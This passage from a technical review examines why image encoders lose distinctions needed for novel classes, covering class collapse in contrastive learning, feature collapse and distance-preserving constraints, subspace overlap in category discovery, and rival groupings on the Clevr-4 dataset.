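| TinyImageNet (67 / 200) | 43.9 | 45.8 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
| Average | 59.4 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The class-conditional term added 7.3 points on average, and the full method added 11.1. But the ordinary contrastive loss, which pushes every image away from all others, did slightly better on average than the class-conditional term. The results are therefore good evidence for adding some repulsion between images of the same class, but not for limiting it to that class.

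Most of the average gain from the class-conditional term came from CIFAR-10, where the broad labels were "animal" and "vehicle". Chen and colleagues suggest that collapse happens more easily with few broad classes, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The handwritten digits also had only two broad labels, 0–4 and 5–9, yet the supervised contrastive loss alone reached 95.4% accuracy on them. An encoder that kept only the broad class could get at most 20% on either dataset, so collapse was far from complete in both.

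Accuracy was much lower on breeds. On Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds, it was 15.0% with the supervised contrastive loss. Adding the class-conditional term raised it to 16.5%, and adding the autoencoder as well raised it to 20.8%. On bird species, the class-conditional term slightly lowered accuracy, from 7.8% to 7.5%.

### Learned early, then forgotten

Networks can learn to distinguish subclasses and later lose that ability. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with the supervised contrastive loss. They tracked its accuracy on the 100 subclasses with linear probes. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 rounds of training, reaching around 80% for some subclasses. It then fell to a low level, although accuracy on the superclasses never dropped.

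Yang and colleagues had seen a similar sequence with cross-entropy. When they split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, the vectors first formed ten clusters, based on the images, and later twenty, based on the labels. But in their experiment with merged classes, the subclasses were still distinct after 1,000 rounds. The two studies used different losses, and airplanes and dogs are easier to keep apart than natural subclasses, so it is unclear whether the loss or the choice of subclasses matters more.

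Minimising the loss does not by itself force this forgetting. Xue and colleagues showed this for a linear encoder and a simpler contrastive loss, which uses squared similarities instead of softmax. In this setting, every minimum merges the training images of a class, but some minima still separate the subclasses of new images.

A small example shows how this is possible. Each dog is described by three numbers, one for fluffiness and two for accidental details of the photograph. The training set has a fluffy dog at (1, 1, 0) and a smooth one at (−1, 0, 1). One encoder takes fluffiness, subtracts the second number and adds the third, so both dogs collapse to 0. But a new fluffy dog at (1, 0, 0) gets 1 and a new smooth dog at (−1, 0, 0) gets −1, because the accidental details no longer cancel the fluffiness. An encoder that ignores all three numbers and always gives 0 also collapses the training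 dogs, but it cannot separate new ones.

The encoder that ignores fluffiness has smaller weights. Xue and colleagues proved that, when inputs have far more dimensions than there are training images, the minimum with the smallest weights typically leaves a linear classifier no better than chance at identifying subclasses, while another minimum lets it identify them almost perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, tends to find simple solutions, and Xue and colleagues conjecture that this *simplicity bias* causes the forgetting. Researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent favours small weights in this kind of problem.

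The equation for each training step suggests how forgetting might happen. If $W$ is the encoder's weight matrix, each step changes it in proportion to

$$W M_+ - W M W^\top W M$$

where $M_+$ describes how features vary across the class averages and $M$ how they vary across all training images, in both cases measured from zero. Early in training the weights are small, and the second term is negligible because it contains $W$ three times. The first term strengthens features that are prominent in the class averages. Fluffiness can be one of them if its average over all the animals is not zero.

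As the weights grow, the second term catches up with the first in size and weakens features that vary across individual images. Fluffiness varies more between individual animals than between the class averages, so the network starts to lose that feature. The difference between dogs and cats survives because it is strong in the class averages. In a simulation, the subclass feature was strongest almost exactly when the two terms became equal in size. Xue and colleagues proved that the network learns the subclass feature early in training under certain conditions, but they offer this explanation of why it later forgets the feature only as an intuition.

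Stopping training early might therefore preserve subclasses, but directly finding the best moment to stop would require subclass labels. The pattern could also help explain why Galanti and colleagues got better accuracy on novel classes from networks earlier in training, although they did not use this loss.

Adding a self-supervised contrastive loss improved subclass accuracy without subclass labels. With a weight of 0.8 on the supervised loss and 0.2 on the self-supervised one, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 26.11% to 41.37%. The original 26.11% was not far above the 20% that an encoder could reach from the superclass alone. Chen and colleagues measured 56.1% for the supervised contrastive loss on the same kind of task, but they used a different architecture and added cross-entropy. The severity of collapse therefore seems to depend heavily on the training set-up.

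### How much self-supervision is enough?

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much weight the self-supervised loss needs. They gave it a weight of $\alpha$ and the supervised loss a weight of $1-\alpha$. With $K$ classes of $n$ images each, the vectors that minimise the combined loss keep some variance inside every class if and only if

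$$\alpha > \frac{Kn - 1 + E}{(K-1)n + nE}, \qquad E = \exp\left(\frac{K}{(K-1)\tau}\right)$$

With ten classes and many images per class, $\alpha$ must exceed 0.549 when $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.804 when $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the required weight falls to $1/n$.

The value $1/n$ is where two forces balance. When a class has collapsed and $\tau$ is very small, almost the whole denominator comes from the class's $n$ identical vectors, $n-1$ of which belong to other images. These push the image away with a relative strength of $(n-1)/n$, while the supervised loss pulls it back with a strength of $1-\alpha$, so the push is stronger if $\alpha > 1/n$. At a higher $\tau$, other classes make up more of the denominator, so the push inside the class weakens and $\alpha$ must be larger.

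In training, $n$ is the number of images per class in a batch, which can be small. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with $\tau = 0.1$ and batches of 256, or about 2.6 images per class. For these values the formula gives a threshold of about 0.39. A batch of 256 cannot contain equally many images of 100 classes, as the theorem requires, but the measured variance did stay close to zero until about that point. The table also gives the average accuracy of linear probes on 11 other image collections:

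| Self-supervised weight $\alpha$ | Variance within classes | Transfer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06 |

Preventing collapse improved the result by only about one point, whereas removing the supervised loss altogether left it about six points below the best result. The gain may be small because Lee and colleagues measured variance after the projection network but tested transfer on the encoder underneath. Some test classes may also not have been novel, since one of the 11 collections consists of dog breeds taken from ImageNet.

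A class can also have variance without its subclasses being separated. In the best arrangement under this theory, all images of a class are equally far apart, so a poodle is no closer to another poodle than to a beagle. The condition prevents all dog images from being mapped to one point, but whether they group by breed still depends on the network and the altered copies, as in the work of Chen and colleagues.

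Lee and colleagues prefer the ordinary self-supervised loss to the class-conditional term because the latter, used alone, can be at its minimum even when images of the same class are farther apart than images of different classes. In their comparison, the choice made little difference to average transfer accuracy, which was 69.06% with the ordinary loss and 68.84% with the class-conditional term. The original supervised contrastive loss reached 68.37%.

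### The cost for known classes

Keeping differences inside classes caused almost no loss of accuracy in experiments, though it could plausibly make the known classes harder to separate. In the arrangements that Lee and colleagues derived, the variance within classes and the variance between class means add up to 1, so more variance within classes brings the means closer together. The classes don't necessarily overlap as a result.

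Chen and colleagues found that adding the class-conditional term raised accuracy on the training labels from 96.5% to 98.1% on the two broad classes of CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 78.3% on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell in only one of nine comparisons, from 99.3% to 99.2% on handwritten digits with all ten labels.

In a harder test, Xue and colleagues added a channel of random values to each CIFAR-100 image and kept it the same in the altered copies. This gave the model an easy but useless way to match the copies under the self-supervised loss. Compared with the supervised loss alone, combining the two losses still raised accuracy on the known superclasses from 61.10% to 63.94% and on their subclasses from 28.13% to 35.72%. With only the self-supervised loss, superclass accuracy fell to 52.32%, but subclass accuracy, at 34.11%, was still higher than with the supervised loss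 alone.

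## Novel inputs drawn into the space of known classes

Training on known classes can erase differences between inputs that share a label. It can also affect where the encoder puts inputs from outside those classes. Papers describe three ways this can go wrong, and the stag example can illustrate each:

- In *feature collapse*, a novel input gets nearly the same feature vector as a known one. The poorer encoder records only the background, so it puts a reindeer on snow at (1, 0), exactly where the polar bears are.
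- In *subspace overlap*, novel vectors lie along directions that the known classes already use. If stags are at (−1, 1) and polar bears at (1, −1), all the known vectors lie on one diagonal line. A reindeer at (−3, 3) is on the same line but far from both classes.
- In *dimensional collapse*, the vectors of all inputs use few of the available directions. An encoder with 512 numbers might put grizzlies, polar bears, stags and reindeer at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along a single line and never use the other 511 directions.

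Only feature collapse makes separation impossible, since every class is still distinct in the other two examples. Dimensional collapse leads to overlap because novel vectors have no directions separate from those of the known classes. Overlap can also occur without dimensional collapse, for instance if known and novel classes share the same hundred directions.

### How a distant input lands on a known class

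*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "feature collapse". The paper's detector scores an input by its distance from the nearest class centre. Training pulls each training image's vector towards the centre of its own class and away from the others, but the loss does not control where other inputs go.

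One example uses inputs that consist of two numbers, both usually close to zero. The label depends only on the sign of the first number, so the best classifier ignores the second. An encoder may then map (1, 1000) to the same point as (1, 0). A detector should flag the 1000 if the second number is a medical measurement, but the encoder is right to ignore it if the number is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to determine which differences a detector should respond to.

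A follow-up paper, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), shows the effect in a plot. A network trained to separate two round clouds of points in a plane squashed the plane almost to a line, and a marked point from an empty region ended up on top of one of the classes.

This network fed a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The training objective for such models encourages collapse because it includes the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between inputs, a term that training pushes down. For two inputs with similarity $k$, the determinant without noise is $1 - k^2$, which falls to zero as their feature vectors merge. Training therefore favours merging inputs whenever this does not worsen the fit to the labels.

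### Limits on shrinking and stretching

The usual remedy is to limit how much the encoder $f$ may change the distance between any two inputs:

$$L_1 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \leq \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \leq L_2 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert, \qquad 0 < L_1 \leq L_2$$

An encoder that satisfies this condition is *bi-Lipschitz*. The upper limit keeps a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, at least for inputs that are far apart. If $L_1 = 0.5$ and a novel photograph is at least 10 units from every training photograph, its feature vector must be at least 5 units from every training vector.

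This does not guarantee that a detector will work, because the distances between inputs are distances between lists of pixel values. A new photograph of a stag may also be 10 units from every training photograph because the stag is standing in a different part of the frame. A detector that rejects everything 5 or more units from the training data could reject the stag too. The condition only keeps images with different pixels from merging, and doesn't make images of one novel class cluster together.

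The lower limit can be met without changing $f$. One design in *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) appends the raw input to the feature vector, giving $[f(x), x]$. Two such vectors are always at least as far apart as their inputs, so the lower limit holds with $L_1 = 1$ even if $f$ has collapsed completely.

### What real encoders preserve

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a *gradient penalty*. If $K_c$ is the similarity of an input to the centre of class $c$, the penalty is

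$$\lambda \left( \left\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \right\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the gradient towards length 1 so that the output should react neither too strongly nor too weakly to changes in the input. Penalising only long gradients did not work in the paper's experiments, since a function that gives every input the same output would incur no penalty.

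They describe their explanation of why the penalty works as speculative. The penalty controls only the length of the gradient, so the output can stay the same when the input changes at right angles to the gradient. For example, a function that returns the first of two input numbers has the gradient (1, 0) everywhere. It would incur no penalty, yet it returns the same output for (1, 1000) and (1, 0).

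The method can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network, and that replacing the gradient penalty helped.

The replacement was *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. It is used with residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, giving $f(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, the block multiplies them by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. With $c = 0.5$, ten successive blocks can shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its size or stretch it by a factor of about 58, so even a valid guarantee can be very loose.

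For most image encoders the guarantee is not valid at all. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, a team that included van Amersfoort, identified two problems:

1. Researchers often allow $c$ to be larger than 1 because this works better in practice. The 2021 detector used a limit of 3. The correction could then be $g(x) = -x$, which maps every input to zero.
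2. An encoder with fewer outputs than inputs cannot be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the 2021 detector's feature vector has 640. At any image there are therefore at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the vector almost unchanged. Many tiny steps in such directions lead to a very different image with nearly the same vector.

Images found by taking such steps need not look like photographs, so the theorem does not show whether the encoder preserves distances between real ones. Smith and colleagues proved a weaker result about the coarse content of images, such as large shapes and broad patches of colour. If two images differ mainly in coarse content, a residual block with $c < 1$ preserves at least a fixed fraction of that difference, and the steps that shrink the image remove only finer detail. The result extends to a whole network only if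 the difference remains mainly coarse at every layer, which they did not prove. Even where the result holds, it does not guarantee that the encoder preserves fine markings that may distinguish two similar species.

The original claim is still in use. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* assumes that spectral normalisation makes the encoder bi-Lipschitz. The software library *probly* (2026) describes the result more cautiously as "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

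### Does preserving distances improve detection?

In 2020, the gradient penalty raised the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network with the same architecture scored 0.906, so more than half of the gain only brought the distance-based detector up to the level of the ordinary network. With clothing as the known classes and handwritten digits as the novel ones, a weak penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but the strongest penalty lowered it to 0.934.

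The 2021 comparison shows a larger difference, but much of it may come from the architecture. Two Gaussian-process detectors scored 0.498 and 0.876 without the constraint and 0.959 and 0.958 with it. The unconstrained versions used a VGG-19 network, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. A plain Wide ResNet, with neither the constraint nor the Gaussian process, already scored 0.932.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that constrained encoders suffered less feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or tissue images. The constraint also made classification worse on altered images of known classes. For example, an encoder trained on grey digits did worse on coloured ones if the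 constraint made it preserve colour information. Training the network to reconstruct its input, which Dietterich had reported as helpful for detection, did not prevent feature collapse in these tests.

Nearly all these experiments used novel images that look very different from the known ones, such as house numbers and animals. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about novel classes that resemble known ones, and they did not test whether several novel classes stay separate from one another.

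### Measuring overlap

Overlap matters most in generalized category discovery, where the network trains on known and novel classes together. Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*, measure it with the *subspace overlap coefficient*:

$$\text{SOC} = \frac{\lVert Z_{\text{new}} P_{\text{old}} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_{\text{new}} \rVert_F^2}$$

Each row of $Z_{\text{new}}$ is the feature vector of one novel image. The matrix $P_{\text{old}}$ projects vectors onto the $k$ directions in which the labelled known images vary most, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The coefficient is the share of the novel vectors' total squared length that lies in those $k$ directions, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

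In the richer encoder, stags are at (−1, 1) and polar bears at (1, −1). The known images vary only along the diagonal, whose unit vector is $u = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A reindeer on bare rock is at $z = (0, 1)$, and its overlap is

$$\frac{(z \cdot u)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2} = \frac{(1/\sqrt{2})^2}{1} = 0.5$$

A reindeer on snow, at (1, 1), has an overlap of 0. A reindeer among foliage, at (−1, 1), has an overlap of 1 and coincides with the stags. The reindeer at (−3, 3) also has an overlap of 1, although it is far from them.

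The coefficient depends heavily on $k$. With $k = 2$ in this example, every vector has an overlap of 1. If novel vectors were spread evenly over $d$ directions, their expected overlap would be $k/d$. A change in overlap at a fixed $k$ is therefore easier to interpret than a single value.

### When labelled images dominate the updates

Zheng and colleagues attribute the overlap to how the training signals combine. Each training step updates the network's weights using the sum of two gradients, one from the labelled images and one from the unlabelled images. The labelled gradients tend to be consistent because the labels are reliable, while the unlabelled gradients vary much more because they depend on the network's own uncertain predictions.

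Suppose the labelled images all push the weights in the direction (1, 0), while three unlabelled images push towards (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The three unlabelled pushes cancel out, so the labelled images alone determine the update. All images pass through the same weights, so this update also moves the vectors of novel images in a way that suits the known classes. Unlabelled images of known classes add to the effect.

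The unlabelled images can also disturb learning from the labelled ones. Early in SimGCD's training on bird species, the cosine between the gradient from the labels alone and the combined gradient averaged 0.73. Zheng and colleagues call the two effects together *gradient entanglement*.

Their correction has two parts. The first pulls the vectors of labelled images towards those of a reference network trained only on labelled data. The second weakens the part of each unlabelled image's gradient that lies in the known directions, more strongly for images whose vectors align less with those directions. For the reindeer on bare rock, their settings would weaken the part along the diagonal by about 22%.

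The table gives the average overlap during the first 200 training steps, along with final accuracy on novel classes in per cent:

| Method and dataset | Overlap before | Overlap after | Novel accuracy before | Novel accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD, birds | 0.648 | 0.492 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| SimGCD, cars | 0.811 | 0.621 | 45.0 | 56.6 |
| SimGCD, aircraft | 0.864 | 0.714 | 51.8 | 56.3 |
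| LegoGCD, birds | 0.647 | 0.484 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| LegoGCD, cars | 0.811 | 0.614 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| LegoGCD, aircraft | 0.864 | 0.711 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| SelEx, birds | 0.590 | 0.446 | 72.8 | 87.9 |
| SelEx, cars | 0.602 | 0.447 | 50.3 | 57.0 |
| SelEx, aircraft | 0.603 | 0.577 | 53.3 | 65.7 |

Overlap fell and novel accuracy rose in every row, but larger drops in overlap did not always come with larger gains in accuracy. For LegoGCD on birds, overlap fell sharply and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. For SelEx on aircraft, overlap barely changed and accuracy rose by 12.4 points. The overlap figures cover only the start of training, which may explain some of this mismatch. Over four methods and five datasets, novel accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average, though SelEx lost 6.6 points on CIFAR-100. These accuracies come from Hungarian matching, which can inflate novel scores.

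The ablation also does not fit the overlap explanation well. The part that only anchors the labelled images raised SimGCD's novel accuracy on cars from 45.0% to 55.6%, while the part that steers unlabelled images away from the known directions raised it only to 49.6%. With SelEx, steering alone lowered novel accuracy on cars from 50.3% to 47.9%, but on birds it helped slightly more than anchoring. Zheng and colleagues suggest that anchoring gives the network more stable features that transfer to novel classes. If so, a good part of the improvement came from learning the known classes better.

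### Leading and residual directions

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Recognition Meets Discovery*, tested more directly where the useful information lies. They ordered the directions in a trained SimGCD network's feature space by how much the feature vectors varied along each, then measured accuracy using only the leading directions or only the remaining, *residual* ones.

On CIFAR-100, keeping the leading directions raised accuracy on known classes by 2.9 points and lowered it on novel classes by 24.7. Keeping the residual directions raised accuracy on novel classes by 4.1 points and had only a mild effect on known classes. On aircraft, removing the leading directions lowered accuracy on known classes by 37.4 points, while accuracy on novel classes stayed the same or improved.

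This is good evidence that the leading directions alone miss much of what separates novel classes. Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that recognition and discovery compete for space in the features. The CIFAR-100 result supports this conclusion less well than the aircraft result does, because the residual directions on CIFAR-100 served both known and novel classes. The leading directions may also mostly describe known classes simply because 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 are known.

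They built a training method on this idea. It applies the supervised loss to the leading directions and the unsupervised loss to the residual ones, and recomputes the directions every five rounds. They also tried other assignments on bird species, with accuracy in per cent:

| Supervised loss on | Unsupervised loss on | All classes | Known | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | All directions | 60.3 | 65.6 | 57.7 |
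| Leading | Leading | 63.6 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Residual | Residual | 65.1 | 74.5 | 60.4 |
| Residual | Leading | 65.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| Leading | Residual | 66.1 | 76.6 | 60.9 |

The reversed assignment, in the fourth row, gave the best accuracy on novel classes, 2.3 points above the intended one. If discovering novel classes depended on the residual directions, reversing the losses should have lowered that accuracy. Liu and colleagues say the results support their division of roles, but they do so only for known classes and overall accuracy.

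One possible explanation is that the two losses interfere less when they act on different directions, regardless of which loss acts on which directions. The directions can also change roles during training. An unsupervised loss on the leading directions may make them encode differences between novel classes, even if they mostly described known classes at first. The spectral experiment examined a trained network, so it could not show the effects of changing the training.

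### Few directions in narrow datasets

Dimensional collapse can be severe when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as microscope images of tissue. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets of this kind in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. The feature vectors had 2,048 dimensions, but on six of the eight datasets their effective rank was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of known classes. With six known classes of colon tissue, the effective rank was 5.2.

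They attribute the collapse to the staining, colours and texture that all the images share. Because these properties do not help tell the classes apart, training does not favour features that encode them. The tissue classifier may therefore lack the features that would make a satellite photograph stand out. Representations trained on the rock and rubbish datasets did not collapse in this way, probably because images within each class varied so much. Starting from DINOv2 did not prevent the collapse, as effective rank still fell during training on the narrow dataset.

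To counter this, Yang and colleagues used a frozen DINOv2 network as a teacher. They took the teacher's vectors, removed the directions that separated the known classes, and trained a new network to predict what was left while it also learned the labels. Effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs, and on colon tissue it went from 5.2 to 12.1.

They define their error rate the other way round from the usual FPR95. It is the share of *known* images that a detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the novel ones, so random scores would give 95%. These are the averages for Mahalanobis distance:

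| Features | Images from other domains (%) | Held-out classes in the same domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 32.02 | 80.76 |
| ResNet-50, labels and teacher | 13.94 | 59.07 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 1.09 | 81.21 |

The teacher helped in both tests, although detection of held-out classes remained poor. The increase in rank may not have caused the improvement, because the teacher also supplied information from a much larger image collection. Frozen DINOv2 detected images from other domains almost perfectly but did worse on held-out classes than the network trained only on labels. Features that separate tissue from satellite photographs may not separate one kind of tissue from another.

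### Spreading the vectors out

In category discovery, some researchers counter dimensional collapse by adding a loss that rewards the use of more directions. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery via Token Manifold Capacity Learning*, use the class token, the vector in which a vision transformer summarises an image. They stack the class tokens of the unlabelled images in a batch into a matrix $Z$ and add

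$$L = -\lVert Z \rVert_* = -\sum_r \sigma_r$$

where the $\sigma_r$ are the singular values of $Z$. Their sum is the *nuclear norm*, which the loss tries to make as large as possible. The vectors have length 1, so they cannot simply grow.

For four unit vectors, the nuclear norm is 2 when all are identical (one non-zero singular value of 2), 2.83 when they form two pairs of identical vectors with the pairs at right angles (two singular values of $\sqrt{2}$), and 4 when all are at right angles to each other. The loss is therefore lower for two classes than for a single point, but it is lowest when every image is separated from every other. Only the discovery method's other losses keep images of the same class together.

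Tang and colleagues added the loss to four discovery methods. Average gains in accuracy on novel classes ranged from 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and Herbarium 19 to 3.2 points on birds. One method, CMS, lost 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on cars. The loss also improved CMS's estimates of the number of classes, from 176 to 180 for the 200 bird species and from 149 to 159 for the 196 car models.

Spreading features over more directions does not always help. Tang and colleagues also tried VICReg, an older loss that keeps features varied and uncorrelated. With VICReg, average accuracy on novel classes across birds, cars and aircraft rose from 50.5% to 52.0% for SimGCD but fell from 49.2% to 46.6% for CMS. Their own loss gave 52.4% for SimGCD and 50.3% for CMS. The extra directions help only if they distinguish classes, which a loss that rewards only spread cannot ensure.

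### Does overlap always harm novel classes?

Novel classes can share useful features with known ones. In the richer encoder, the diagonal that separates stags from polar bears also separates reindeer from grizzlies on bare rock, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both novel classes have an overlap of 0.5. If the encoder kept only the diagonal, they would still lie 1.41 apart, on opposite sides of zero. Steering novel images away from this direction could remove a difference that category discovery relies on.

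Overlap does not determine whether novel classes are separate from one another. Reindeer among foliage and grizzlies on snow have an overlap of 1, yet they are as far apart as stags and polar bears. If both animals were instead mapped to the same point, in a direction at right angles to the diagonal, their overlap would be 0, but no clustering algorithm could tell them apart.

The experiments also suggest that features learned from known classes can help with novel ones. Anchoring the labelled images improved novel accuracy in all four of Zheng and colleagues' ablations. Networks trained on narrow datasets, including tissue labels, also detected held-out classes better than frozen DINOv2.

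Liu and colleagues even use the known classes to describe the novel ones. Their method measures how similar each image is to the average vector of every known class, then pulls together images that are probably novel and have similar scores across those classes. A reindeer might score 0.7 for stags and 0.1 for polar bears, and a grizzly the reverse. Adding this step to a version of the method with fixed directions raised SimGCD's accuracy on novel bird classes from 56.1% to 58.5% but left CMS's at 63.0%.

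## When the features sort inputs by a different criterion

Feature vectors can form tight clusters that have little to do with the classes a researcher wants, as with the house-number photographs that clustered by colour and font. A low score on those photographs could mean that the encoder represents digits poorly, or that the algorithm had no information that it should sort by digit.

### Shortcuts and rival groupings

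A *shortcut* is a property that correlated with a label in training but does not define the class, such as the snow behind the polar bears. *Novel Class Discovery for Point Cloud Segmentation* (2025) gives an example from 3D scans, in which a network may learn a prominent circular support even though the class depends on the legs.

Zhu and colleagues warn that shortcuts can mislead a system that rejects unknown classes. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Identifying Latent Concepts and Structures for Generalized Category Discovery*, argue that shortcuts can also merge novel classes. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and the patch vectors mix parts of the object with background and texture, so two classes photographed in similar surroundings may end up in one cluster.

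A rival grouping is a different but legitimate way to sort the same images. For example, someone could sort packets of pasta by pasta shape or by packaging colour.

The same property can be a shortcut in one task and the sorting criterion in another. The Stanford 40 collection shows people performing 40 actions, and some of its photographs also have labels for location and mood. A network that recognised cooking from the kitchen would be using a shortcut, but the kitchen is what matters when sorting by location. More varied training images can weaken a shortcut by breaking its link with the label, but they can't determine which of two legitimate groupings somebody wants.

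### Four ways to sort the same images

Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman created the Clevr-4 collection for *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* to study this problem. Each computer-generated image shows one to ten objects, all with the same shape, colour and texture. The images can be grouped by shape, colour, texture or count. Each grouping has ten classes, so the number of classes does not reveal which grouping is wanted. The generator chooses the four properties independently, so an image's colour gives essentially no information about its shape.

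K-means uses only the feature vectors, so its clusters are the same whichever grouping the researchers score them against. Clusters that matched shape perfectly would have 100% accuracy on shape and about 10% on each of the other three groupings, for an average of about 32.5%. The best of the ten encoders averaged 33.5%, slightly higher because matching clusters to classes adds a little accuracy by chance. These are the accuracies of six of them, in per cent:

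| Encoder | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 13.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| MoCo v2, contrastive | 13.0 | 77.5 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| CLIP | 12.4 | 78.7 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
| DINO | 16.0 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| DINOv2 | 11.6 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| MAE | 15.1 | 13.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

Nine of the ten encoders favoured shape. The exception was MAE, which favoured colour. One plausible reason is that MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, so it has to predict their colours, whereas contrastive methods often change an image's colours and train the network to ignore the change.

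In one experiment, the accuracy of Vaze and colleagues' 2022 discovery method depended heavily on how the images were altered. With light cropping and flipping, the method was 84.5% accurate on the colour grouping. Altering the colours instead lowered this to 26.1%. Blanking out parts of the images lowered accuracy on the count grouping from 65.2% to 46.6%.

A score near 10% can also mean that the property is present in the features but not dominant. Removing the three leading principal components from MAE's vectors raised k-means accuracy on shape almost sevenfold but lowered it on colour.

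### Labels for half the classes

In another set of experiments, the system received labels for five of the ten classes in one grouping, such as five colours, and had to sort the unlabelled images into all ten. The researchers trained a small ResNet-18 from scratch with three discovery methods. The table gives percentage accuracy on the five novel classes. The last method, μGCD, is their own and takes its guessed labels from a slowly changing average of the network.

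| Method | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, then clustering | 45.3 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 60.1 |
| SimGCD | 40.2 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 53.9 |
| μGCD | 55.5 | 92.1 | 99.2 | 65.2 |

The network now grouped the same images well by shape or by colour, depending on the labels. Texture and count were harder, although its accuracy on their known classes was at least 95%. The network was large enough to learn every grouping, since it reached at least 96.8% accuracy on each when given labels for all ten classes.

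The count experiment suggests that a network can extend a criterion beyond the range its labels cover. The labels covered one to five objects, but the feature vectors were roughly ordered by the number of objects up to ten.

Pretraining on large image collections did not reliably help. SimGCD's overall accuracy on count was 67.6% with the small network trained from scratch, 53.0% starting from MAE and 51.3% starting from DINOv2. On texture, however, starting from DINOv2 raised accuracy from 58.1% to 76.5%. An encoder's bias toward one property can therefore persist through further training with labels, though the networks also differed in architecture.

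Common test datasets can hide this problem. On 200 bird species, k-means on DINOv2 vectors reached 71.1% accuracy on the novel species without labels, while SimGCD, starting from the same encoder, reached 68.3%. The encoder's strongest grouping already matched species fairly well, so a high score on birds is weak evidence that a method has learned the criterion from the labels. Cars are a better test because k-means reached only 31.8% on them, compared with 66.6% for SimGCD.

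### Why unlabelled images do not settle the matter

Suppose four people give the unlabelled Clevr-4 images to the same program, and each wants them grouped by a different one of the four properties. The program has the same input each time, so it can satisfy at most one of them. Better features don't remove this difficulty, because even an encoder that represented all four properties perfectly and equally would distinguish 10,000 combinations, and nothing in the images would favour one way of merging them into ten classes.

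A low clustering score can therefore result from poor features or from not specifying the criterion for grouping the inputs. A linear probe helps distinguish these causes because its training labels supply the criterion.

Labels from known classes also partly specify the criterion. Two images with the same label but different shapes are evidence against sorting by shape. On Clevr-4, about nine in ten pairs of images with the same colour differ in shape, so when the labels are colours, a few labelled images are enough to rule out shape. Real labels are often less clear because several properties occur together. If every labelled strawberry is both red and heart-shaped, the label does not show whether colour or shape matters.

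*When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* (Sun, Shi et al., 2023) uses mushrooms to illustrate how the known class influences grouping. A system may group red mushrooms together if the known class is strawberries, or umbrella-shaped mushrooms if the known class is umbrella-shaped objects.

Their theory explains this for one contrastive loss. The theory weights each pair of images by how likely training is to treat them as a match. Minimising the loss with feature vectors of $k$ numbers then amounts to keeping the $k$ strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, in the table of weights.

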